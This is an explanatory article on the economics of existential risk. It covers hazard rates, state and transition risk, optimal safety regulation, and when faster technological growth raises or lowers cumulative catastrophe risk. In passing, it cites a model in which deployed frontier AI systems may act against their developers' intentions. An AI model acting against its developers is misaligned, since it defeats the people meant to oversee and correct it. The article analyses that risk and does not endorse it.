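# Policy distortions in the regulation of hazardous technologies, and the choice between acceleration and risk reduction

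## The choice between speed and safety, and what a policy distortion is

Nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals, new medicines, research on dangerous viruses and advanced artificial intelligence all bring benefits but could cause serious harm, and governments regulate them to reduce that risk. But licensing delays products, safety systems take money that could have been spent elsewhere, and bans give up whatever the banned activity would have produced. Economists who study the largest possible harms ask how much delay, expense and lost output is worth accepting for greater safety, and whether a society that wants to survive should speed up technology or slow it down. Their answer depends on how good the regulation is.

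The harm studied in most of this literature is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. No such event is on record, so most of the evidence on how well regulators handle danger comes from smaller harms, such as reactor accidents and drug side effects.

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at a given moment, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk. The survival probability, the chance that the catastrophe never happens, is e to the power of minus the cumulative risk.

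At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the hazards over the next 100 years add up to 0.1, so the chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. Subtracting the sum from one gives nearly the same answer, but only because the sum is small. Over 1,000 years the hazards add up to 1, and subtraction would give no chance of survival, while the correct figure is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. The same method works with monthly rates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of limits on AI development, gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and implies about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

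*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets the present-day hazard in its simulation at 0.1 percent a year, a figure taken from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work. Andrew Leigh's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, which is about 0.18 percent a year if the hazard is constant. Both figures are judgments. Estimates of the natural hazard, from asteroids and the like, have a firmer basis in the fossil and geological record, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite one that puts it below one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from human activity.

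A hazard rate that stays at 0.1 percent a year forever makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the sum of the risk over time grows without limit. If the rate instead halves every century, the sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, and the survival probability is about 82 percent. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for the sum to stay finite. A measure that makes the next decade safer can therefore reduce the chance of long-run survival if it also delays the fall in the hazard rate.

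### State risk and transition risk

State risk accrues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Existing nuclear arsenals are an example, because each further year they remain in place adds to the risk. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) notes that the remaining warheads could still destroy every city of more than 100,000 people, and that on at least two occasions a single person's decision stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war in the 81 years since 1945, and Nielsen asks whether the world will manage another 81, or a thousand.

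Transition risk, sometimes called step risk, comes from the step of developing a new technology. Nielsen recounts that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded that it would not. If they had been wrong, the first such explosion would have been fatal whenever it happened, and waiting would have helped only if somebody had used the time to find the mistake.

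The distinction between state risk and step risk seems to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. It matters because speed affects the two risks differently. Suppose a society passes through a level of technology that carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If the passage takes 20 years instead of 10, the cumulative state risk doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent. The step risk of a test with a 1 percent chance of disaster is the same at either speed. So there is a general reason to leave a risky state quickly, but the EA Forum entry finds no general presumption for or against taking a risky step quickly.

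A single technology can create both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's model of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), a deployed system creates state risk every month it is in use, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates transition risk. Slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A full pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the deployed systems remain dangerous. In Gan's account, extra time is valuable only if safety research during that time produces better protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

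### What speeds up, and what slows down

Acceleration means moving faster along a given path of technology, across all sectors unless a sector is named. The economic argument for speed applies to balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate arrives sooner by the same amount. Speeding up one technology has a different effect. For example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

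Leigh uses the same contrast in the Australian Treasury lecture. He separates the stock of dangerous capability from the stock of defensive capacity, and assumes that the probability of extinction rises with the first and falls with the second. Firms capture much of the profit from new capability, but the benefits of defence spill over to rivals and later generations, so he expects private innovation to favour capability even when nobody wants that outcome. If he is right, actual economic growth is some way from balanced.

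Risk-reduction measures differ in a similar way. These are rules, bans or spending that lower the hazard rate but also reduce consumption or slow progress. Some are targeted, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, which acts on one route to an engineered pandemic and leaves most of biology alone. A broad brake, such as a general cut in research, slows dangerous work but also delays vaccines, detection systems and the wealth that would pay for them. Many real proposals fall in between. A moratorium on frontier AI applies to one industry, but the more other fields rely on AI for research, the more it slows them too.

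### Optimal policy and departures from it

Optimal policy sets safety at the level where the risk removed by giving up one more unit of consumption is worth exactly as much as that unit. Further safety is worth more than the consumption given up for it below that level, and less above it.

To illustrate the condition, suppose a society values its whole future at 50 times one year's consumption and faces a hazard of 0.1 percent this year. A measure that costs 1 percent of the year's consumption is worth adopting if it lowers this year's hazard by more than 0.01 ÷ 50, which is 0.02 percentage points, or a fifth of the total. If the best available measure removes 0.04 points at that cost, the society should adopt it. If the next best removes only 0.01 points at the same cost, the society should reject it, so the optimal policy leaves a hazard of 0.06 percent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's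 basic model, a poor society does best to give up no consumption for safety, because consumption is still scarce and the future it would protect is worth comparatively little.

A policy distortion is a lasting gap between actual and optimal policy. The gap can lie in strictness, target, cost or timing. Consider a country whose laboratories work on dangerous viruses:

- The rules are too lax if, say, no laboratory needs a licence, although a cheap licensing system would remove a good deal of risk.
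- They have the wrong target if the licence covers a fixed list of known pathogens while most of the danger comes from altered ones that are not on the list.
- They are too costly if every biology laboratory must meet standards that only the most dangerous work needs. Here the country may get real protection, but it pays more than the protection is worth, or more than a better rule would have charged for it.
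- They are badly timed if they arrive after the dangerous work has spread, or if the government fixes them in detail before anyone understands the danger and then cannot revise them. Gan describes this second problem for frontier AI, where a regulator has to commit to limits before learning how much protection safety research can provide.

A single set of rules can have several of these faults at once, often with opposite effects. The licence with the outdated list is too lax about altered pathogens and may well be too costly for laboratories that handle harmless relatives of the listed ones.

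The definition includes the word "lasting" because a mistake that officials correct within a year or two hardly changes cumulative risk. Distortions persist when something sustains them, usually an incentive. Leigh, in the Australian Treasury lecture, describes a gap between the benefit of risk reduction to society and the benefit to whoever pays for it. A country that makes its laboratories safer protects every other country too, so each government has reason to let others go first. Successful prevention is also invisible, so politicians get little credit for it. Competition can also sustain a distortion. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence, and find that the risk depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on the technology.

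### Disagreements about values and errors about facts

Two things look like policy distortions from outside and call for different remedies.

One reason governments choose different levels of safety is that they disagree about values, above all about how much the future counts. Economists usually discount future consumption by 3 to 5 percent a year. Leigh points out that applying a 5 percent rate to human lives would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today, and he thinks most people would reject that. People also disagree about whether those who might never be born count at all. Two governments with different views on these questions will choose different levels of safety, and each choice can be optimal given that government's values. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model uses "optimal" in this relative sense. The planner may discount the future at any rate,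 and the policy is optimal by the planner's own values.

It is not always easy to separate a policy distortion from a disagreement about values. The Australian Treasury lecture counts future generations' lack of political representation as one source of distortion, provided that future people have moral weight. A workable rule is to establish what citizens value first, then check whether policy departs from it. If citizens care about their descendants but their government disregards them when setting policy, the policy is distorted. If citizens do not care, a critic of the policy disagrees with their ethics, and better institutions will not resolve that disagreement.

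The other is an honest error about facts. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes was inert. Nielsen reports that the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. A safety officer who valued every life correctly, and had no incentive to cut corners, would still have planned for too small an explosion. Avoiding the mistake required better physics. An error becomes a distortion when incentives keep it from being corrected, for instance when the people who could measure a danger would lose money or office by finding it. Errors and distortions can be hard to tell apart in practice, because estimates of extreme risk rest on thin evidence even when everyone is trying to get them right.

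### Where the question comes from

Aschenbrenner began this line of work with a draft called *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In its model, existential risk rises and then falls as an economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. People today might then be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to be willing to pay for protection. Richer societies tend to give up more consumption for safety, which is called the wealth effect on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a review of the research, concluded from models of this type that faster growth might mean fewer years of danger overall, but that safety may still deserve priority over growth, all else being equal.

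In their December 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner extended the case for speed. They found that under optimal regulation, general acceleration tends to lower cumulative risk, because a society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to regulate strictly. A slowdown would lower cumulative risk only if there were "a policy failure severe and lasting enough to outweigh" this benefit.

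They cautioned that the result "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". Growth makes the world safer in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, so a society that grew quickly and never regulated would lose much of the benefit. They also conceded that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous when the danger is transition risk, and that it may shrink or reverse when policy is not optimal.

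Because of that last caveat, they called for "further research on the nature of policy distortions around the regulation of risky technologies". Until such research suggests otherwise, they advise that even people who care only about long-run survival should often welcome technological advances despite the short-term hazards. Such people should support risk-reduction measures today only when these are "sufficiently targeted" and slow general progress little enough.

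The condition on policy requires only that regulation eventually balance consumption against safety, not that it be optimal now. But that could take a long time, and in a footnote Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal even at a conventional discount rate. A year later, in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stated the result in terms of a growth rate that minimises risk. This rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. When growth is below this rate, faster development raises consumption without raising cumulative risk.

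## Why faster progress can lower risk when regulation is optimal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model has no regulation, and the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. They then add a planner who can reduce risk by giving up consumption, and finally allow that developing a technology may itself be dangerous. Faster progress lowers cumulative risk without a planner and lowers it further with one, but can raise it if rapid development is dangerous enough.

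### Risk per unit of technology

Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ the speed of progress in units of technology per year. A society whose technology never goes backwards passes through each level once. The risk it runs at a given level is the yearly hazard there multiplied by the time it spends there, and the time per unit of technology is 1/Ȧ. So cumulative risk, X, is a sum over levels of technology as well as a sum over years:

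X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed halves the risk at every level that the faster period covers.

Suppose technological development passes through three stages with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent a year, followed by complete safety. At ten years per stage, cumulative risk is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.05, and the chance of survival is about 95.1 percent. At five years per stage, cumulative risk is 0.025 and the chance of survival is about 97.5 percent. People living through the faster version would see the hazard rate triple after five years instead of ten, and might well conclude that acceleration was making their world more dangerous. Acceleration would increase the risk they faced over the next five years, but it would reduce the total risk across all three stages.

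Now suppose that the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent forever after the last stage. Cumulative risk is then infinite at either speed, so a temporary acceleration cannot make long-run survival less likely. A permanent acceleration may even make long-run survival possible when it otherwise would not be. For example, if the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A and A grows by the same amount each year, cumulative risk grows without limit, though slowly. If A instead grows by the same percentage each year, the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite.

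By contrast, stagnation holds the hazard rate at its present positive level forever, which makes catastrophe certain even if continued growth would have led to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavy emissions and biotechnological hazards. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

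This argument requires the head start to last. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then falls back to its old path, society spends those years at a higher level of technology than it otherwise would, and cumulative risk rises if that level is more dangerous. The argument also addresses only whether catastrophe ever happens, not when. If catastrophe is certain, acceleration may bring it sooner, and in slides for a January 2025 conference Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

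The larger gap is that nothing so far explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. If technology has raised it throughout history, someone who relied on this argument alone would be accelerating technology in what the two economists call "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They introduce policy to explain why the rate would fall.

### A planner who can buy safety

In the model with policy, A is the most a society could consume if it ignored risk. The planner chooses x, the share of this potential that people actually consume. The rest, 1 − x, is the price of safety. It covers both direct spending, on pandemic detection for example, and the output lost through bans on risky ways of producing things. Consumption C and the hazard rate δ are then

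C = A·x and δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

The table explains the symbols and gives the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Level of technology, measured as the highest possible consumption | 2 at the start |
| g | Yearly growth rate of A | 2 percent |
| x | Share of possible consumption that people actually consume | The planner's choice |
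| δ̄ | Overall scale of the hazard | 0.00012 |
| α | Percentage rise in the hazard rate when A rises by 1 percent and x stays the same | 1 |
| β | Percentage fall in the hazard rate when x falls by 1 percent | 2 |
| γ | Percentage fall in the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption rises by 1 percent | 1.5 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which the planner discounts future utility | 2 percent |

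Trammell and Aschenbrenner restrict the exponents in three ways. They assume that α is positive, conceding that technology has made the world more dangerous and will continue to do so if policy stays the same. They assume that β is greater than 1, so that safety spending has diminishing returns. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society could always make itself safer by holding consumption constant and spending everything it gains from new technology on protection.

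The planner maximises the value of civilisation's future, v, which is the total utility expected from now on, discounted at the rate ρ. Utility in any year is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ is 1, where C is consumption. Utility is zero when C is 1, so at that level of consumption life is no better than death.

Consider cutting x by 1 percent. The cut costs 1 percent of consumption, which is worth C^(1−γ)/100 in utility. It also lowers the hazard rate by about β percent, which saves βδv/100 of expected future value. The planner should keep cutting until the cost and the saving are equal:

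C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v

In a poor society the left side is larger even when people consume everything they can, because the hazard is still low and the future is not yet worth much. The planner therefore leaves x at 1, and the hazard rate rises by α percent for every percent of technological growth. This growth gradually raises the hazard, makes the future more valuable and, if γ is above 1, makes an additional percent of consumption matter less, until the two sides are equal. From then on x falls, but more slowly than A rises, so people still get richer every year while giving up a growing share of what they could consume.

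If γ is above 1, this produces the existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate rises until the planner starts to act and then falls. The economist Nancy Stokey found a similar pattern for pollution in 1998, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a hazard function much like her damage function.

The wealth effect depends on the catastrophe being extinction. Extinction destroys the whole value of being alive, which rises relative to the value of an extra unit of consumption as people get richer. If a disaster instead reduced everyone's consumption by a fixed percentage, rich and poor societies would be willing to give up the same share of their consumption to avoid it.

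### Why survival depends on γ

Once the planner is acting, the optimality condition gives the hazard rate directly:

δ = C^(1−γ)/(β·v)

Whether this falls fast enough for long-run survival depends on γ.

When γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1) a year, however much people consume, and v can never exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). With the simulation's values, these limits are 2 and 100. As the society gets rich, v levels off near its limit while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the hazard rate must shrink too. It eventually falls exponentially, and the probability of survival is positive.

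When γ is less than 1, utility has no upper bound. The future becomes more valuable as consumption grows, but an additional percent of consumption becomes more valuable at the same pace. The hazard rate therefore settles at a positive constant, and catastrophe is eventually certain even under optimal policy. At γ = 1, the hazard rate keeps falling, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. Each tenfold increase in t adds the same amount of cumulative risk, so the total still grows without limit.

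So survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1. This condition does not depend on the discount rate ρ, so an impatient planner makes survival less likely than a patient one would, but not impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a permanent, proportional rise in technology affects safety policy much as a proportional cut in ρ does. Getting richer can therefore partly substitute for persuading people to care more about the future.

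They take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, where values up to 2 are standard. This supports the premise, but not conclusively, because economists estimate γ from choices people make at ordinary incomes, while the survival result depends on its value as consumption grows without limit. If future technology offers goods that people value much more than additional amounts of today's goods, the estimates may be a poor guide.

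### What speed adds under optimal policy

Acceleration still shortens the time spent at each level of technology, as it did without a planner. It also leads the planner to regulate more strictly before anyone has become richer, because the future is worth more to people today if they know that growth is about to speed up.

The effect of a temporary boost in technology depends on whether the planner is already buying safety. Raising the level of technology by 10 percent for one year, and then returning to the old path, raises that year's hazard rate by 10 percent (with α = 1) if the planner is not yet buying safety. If the planner is already buying it, the hazard rate that year falls by about 2 percent with the simulation's values, because stricter policy more than offsets the added danger. A lasting acceleration lowers cumulative risk in either case, provided that γ is above 1.

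Growth can also be too slow for survival even if it never stops. Suppose technology grows like t^k, so that its percentage growth rate gradually declines. Then the hazard rate falls fast enough for survival to be possible only if k exceeds (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 with the simulation's values. A society whose technology grew like t^4 would be certain to destroy itself eventually, even if it became very rich and always regulated itself optimally.

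### The simulation

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is year 75. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the starting level of technology so that a year of life today is worth four times annual consumption per person, which roughly matches published estimates. They choose δ̄, α and β so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around year 100, 25 years from now. The date of the peak is therefore an assumption, made partly to give a clear illustration, rather than a prediction.

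The probability of survival from today onward is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. The hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 2 percent a year until it peaks in about 25 years, but this period adds only about 0.03 to the cumulative risk. Nearly all the risk comes during the decline afterwards, because in the long run the hazard rate falls by just 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve.

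Even this slow decline takes up a large share of potential consumption. In the long-run formulas, potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year and actual consumption by 0.8 percent, with the difference going to safety. After a century at these rates, people would consume only about 30 percent of what they could. They would still be roughly twice as rich as at the peak, and the hazard rate would have fallen by about a third. Optimal regulation in this model is therefore far stricter than anything a government has attempted, and the case for speed depends on societies eventually being willing to adopt it.

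To measure the value of speed, the two economists suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead today and then grows as before. The jump removes the risk of the next ten years, which is 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011. This raises the probability of survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent, which is a small gain for skipping a decade. Cutting the hazard rate by 2.6 percent in every future year, without slowing growth, would raise the probability of survival by about as much.

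The planner in the simulation sacrifices nothing for safety until the hazard rate peaks, so the optimal policy today would be to do nothing for another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and attribute it to the shape they chose for the hazard function when x is close to 1. If the first small sacrifices were extremely effective, the planner would start making them immediately, even while the hazard rate was still rising, and the long-run results would be the same. The simulation therefore shouldn't be read as advice to postpone regulation.

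### Will the danger ever recede?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the idea of a temporary time of perils. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for it but thinks Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft is wrong to treat consumption as the driver of existential risk. Thorstad finds it more plausible that the growth of technology drives the most worrying risks, in which case the draft gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

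Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their current model is robust to this criticism. The model does answer the objection as Thorstad put it, because it still produces a Kuznets curve even though technology itself raises the hazard rate, without limit if policy stays the same.

But his doubt can be restated as a doubt that β > α. Substituting x = C/A into the hazard function gives δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β. If β is greater than α, technology makes the world safer when consumption stays constant, and a rich society can spend its way out of danger, which it cannot do if β is smaller. For example, each advance in biology might make engineered pandemics so much easier that the world ends up less safe even after spending all the gains on defence. People in that world might be willing to spend any amount on safety and still find nothing adequate to buy. The wealth effect explains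 why richer societies want more protection, but whether effective protection exists depends on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it exists.

If β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which the paper counts as another way of destroying civilisation. Neither faster nor slower progress can then affect long-run survival, so anyone who cares only about that can ignore this possibility and act as though β were greater than α.

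The fallback works for that person but for few others, because most people also care about how long civilisation lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain, as it is when γ is below 1. A society that stagnates at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year can expect to last 1,000 years. If growth would raise that rate permanently to 0.5 percent, the society can expect to last about 200 years after reaching the higher rate. For someone unsure whether safety will ever be achievable, slowing down therefore has a benefit that the survival probability doesn't measure.

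### When development itself is dangerous

So far all the risk has been state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

δ = δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^ζ·x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly faster progress raises the hazard rate. Doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time the society spends at each level of technology, so the risk of moving from one level to the next is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The table shows the effect of doubling the speed with policy unchanged.

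| ζ | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk over the same stretch of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | 0.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

At ζ = 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when or how quickly people develop it. Bostrom compares this to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are destructive. Drawing faster changes when a destructive ball comes out, but not whether one does. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, the hazard rises less than in proportion to speed, so developing the same technologies faster lowers their total risk.

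Acceleration can lower risk under a wider range of conditions when policy is optimal. Faster development raises the hazard, and the planner responds by devoting more resources to safety. Once the planner has begun to do so, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that threshold is 5, which is very permissive.

This number applies only after the planner has started to sacrifice consumption. Before then, the threshold is still 1. In the simulation, the present falls before that point, so the strict threshold applies today under the simulation's parameters. The result also covers only brief accelerations, because a long one may make the future more or less valuable and so change policy in either direction.

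Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a further caution about their formula, in which a given sacrifice cuts the risk of ten simultaneous experiments by the same percentage as the risk of one. Doing experiments together therefore reduces the sacrifice needed to make each one safer. This fits wastewater monitoring for new diseases, where one system can detect leaks from every laboratory, but not protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. They call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk, and they expect that in other plausible models policy would not tilt the result towards speed.

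If all risk is transition risk, which comes from developing new technology, the safest course is to stop development completely, because society then never faces the dangers of more advanced levels. A society that develops at half speed still faces them all, and at ζ = 1 its cumulative risk is exactly what it would have been at full speed. The safety of stopping therefore doesn't by itself justify slower growth. That requires a separate argument, either that ζ is above 1 or that people will use the extra time to make later steps less dangerous.

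### Is standing still safe?

The economist Charles Jones reaches much more cautious conclusions in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, his answer is that people who care a lot about risk should be very careful about pushing AI forward for economic benefits alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

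The ceiling on utility helps explain why. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's consumption gives a yearly utility of about 1.33, and infinite consumption would give 2. Suppose a society could either stay as it is forever in perfect safety or take a single gamble on infinite wealth. It should refuse the gamble if the chance of extinction is more than one in three. At γ = 2, with a year of life still worth four times annual consumption, the highest acceptable chance drops to one in five. So the curvature that makes a rich society willing to pay for safety also makes it reluctant to take risks to become richer.

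Jones makes an exception for longer lives. If AI could cut ordinary mortality, people might reasonably accept more risk, because they would be weighing one risk of death against another. The ceiling on the value of consumption would then matter much less.

Jones's model corresponds to the case of α = −1 and ζ = 1, in which each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a planner in this case, with γ above 1, develops technology up to some finite level and then stops. Stopping makes sense in the model because it is completely safe there, and the main disagreement is whether it would be safe in reality. Stopping AI development alone would leave nuclear arsenals and existing biotechnology in place. Jones's assumption is a fair simplification if those background dangers are tiny compared with the risk from AI, but otherwise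 his comparison leaves out the risk of waiting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point central to the December 2025 version of their paper. They observe that a growing literature studies the tradeoff between growth and risk in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. They object that if any risky technology already exists, growth can also lower risk, either by bringing technological solutions sooner or by making the planner willing to pay more for safety.

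Their main claim has also changed. According to the December 2024 abstract, speeding up is usually dangerous only when there are "sufficiently extreme policy failures" or when the speed itself creates danger. The new abstract does not mention policy failure and states the result in terms of the growth rate that minimises risk. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh interprets the January 2026 version as showing that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

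A passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains where this growth rate comes from. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises transition risk but lowers state risk. The best growth rate may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

A simple example shows how this works. Suppose policy is fixed, state risk adds a constant s to the yearly hazard, and transition risk adds c·g², where g is the growth rate and c is a constant. The risk for each proportional step in technology is the yearly hazard divided by g:

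s/g + c·g

When growth is close to zero, the first term is very large because the society lives with its existing dangers almost indefinitely. When growth is very fast, the second term dominates. The sum is lowest at the growth rate where the two hazards are equal, s = c·g². If s is zero, as Jones assumes, standing still is safe and the best growth rate is zero.

For any positive s, the safest growth rate is above zero, but it may not exceed the society's current rate. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the economy grows at 2 percent. If transition risk at the current growth rate adds 0.025 percent a year, the safest growth rate is 4 percent, but if it adds 0.4 percent, the safest rate is 1 percent. The society should speed up in the first case and slow down in the second. Determining which case applies would require measuring both hazards and how steeply transition risk rises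 with growth.

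## Which failures of lax regulation overturn the case for speed

The case for speed depends most on whether safety advances when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that a slowdown lowers cumulative risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough, but severity is a poor guide. Even if a government always treated extinction as only a tenth as bad as it is, faster growth would still raise the chance of long-run survival. An acceleration would do serious damage, however, under a government that had the optimal level of safety in every year but set its safety policy on a fixed timetable.

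The four cases below show this using the parameters of the simulation in the last section. The figures are rough arithmetic, not results from the paper. The hazard rate starts at 0.108 percent a year, today's value from the simulation's formula. It grows by 2 percent a year for 25 years, until the planner starts to buy safety, then falls by 0.4 percent a year forever. This adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.48 and a survival probability of about 62 percent. In the full simulation, the future keeps gaining value after the planner starts to act, so the hazard falls a little faster at first and the survival probability is 65 percent.

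### Counting catastrophe at a fraction of its cost

Suppose the planner counts a catastrophe at a constant fraction κ (kappa) of its true cost. Ten equal countries would behave like this, with κ = 0.1, if each paid for its own safety and counted only the losses of its own citizens. The condition for the planner's choice becomes

C^(1−γ) = β·κ·δ·v

Once the planner is giving up consumption for safety, solving this for x shows that undervaluation multiplies the consumed share by κ^(−1/(β+γ−1)), and so multiplies the hazard at a given level of technology by κ^(−β/(β+γ−1)). With κ = 0.1, people consume 2.5 times as much of their potential as they should, and the hazard is 6.3 times too high. The planner also starts making this sacrifice later, when the level of technology is κ^(−1/(α+γ−1)) times higher. Here that factor is 4.6, which takes 77 more years of growth.

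| κ | Hazard at a given level of technology, once mitigation has begun | Extra delay before mitigation begins | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 times | none | 62 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 23 years | 45 percent |
| 0.25 | 3.0 times | 46 years | 28 percent |
| 0.1 | 6.3 times | 77 years | 9 percent |

These figures hold the value of the future, v, fixed, which leaves out two effects. A more dangerous future is worth less, which delays mitigation further. But as the hazard declines, the future gains value, which speeds up the decline. On a rough estimate, the two effects nearly cancel, and survival at κ = 0.1 stays close to 10 percent.

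Even at κ = 0.1, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, as it would under correct policy, because a constant κ changes the hazard's level but not its long-run trend. So speed still helps, since a ten-year leap in technology removes the next ten years of risk. But the leap raises the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 9 percent, while correcting the undervaluation would raise it by 53 points.

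Growth also makes up for the mistake very slowly. At κ = 0.1, a society would have to become 10,000 times more technologically advanced to reach the hazard it would have had with correct policy, which takes about 460 years at 2 percent growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why in an appendix that compares a permanent rise in technology with an equal proportional cut in the discount rate. Such a cut works much like a rise in κ because both make the future count for more. With the simulation's α and β, the rise in technology has the larger effect only if γ is above 3, and the simulation sets γ at 1.5.

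Policy can pursue growth and safety together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* recommends using a separate instrument for each, and compares this to lowering taxes to promote growth while subsidising renewable energy to protect the climate. This advice suits a society with a constant κ well, because both instruments lower cumulative risk, although one accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

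But the fraction has to stay constant. Suppose a planner values catastrophe correctly when mitigation begins, then gives it 0.5 percent less weight each year. The decline in κ exactly offsets the effect of growing wealth, so the hazard stops falling and catastrophe becomes certain. At that rate, κ would take more than four centuries to reach 0.1. A small undervaluation that keeps growing is therefore worse for long-run survival than a constant tenfold one. Permanently raising growth from 2 to 3 percent would make the hazard fall again, so faster growth would be valuable in this society.

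### No safety policy at any level of wealth

If nobody ever gives up consumption for safety, x stays at 1 and the hazard rises without limit as technology advances. Catastrophe is then certain at any speed, and speed affects only when it happens. The table starts from a hazard of a round 0.1 percent a year and gives the median date, by which the chance of catastrophe reaches one half.

| Growth rate of technology | Median date of catastrophe | Technology at that date, relative to today |
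|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 693 years | 1 times |
| 1 percent | 207 years | 8 times |
| 2 percent | 135 years | 15 times |
| 4 percent | 84 years | 29 times |

The argument about time spent at each level of technology is still correct here. The society that grows at 4 percent gets about twice as far before its median date as the one that grows at 2 percent, but it reaches that date in fewer years. Anyone who cares how long people have left would probably choose a row of the table with slower growth, unless the extra wealth is worth a great deal.

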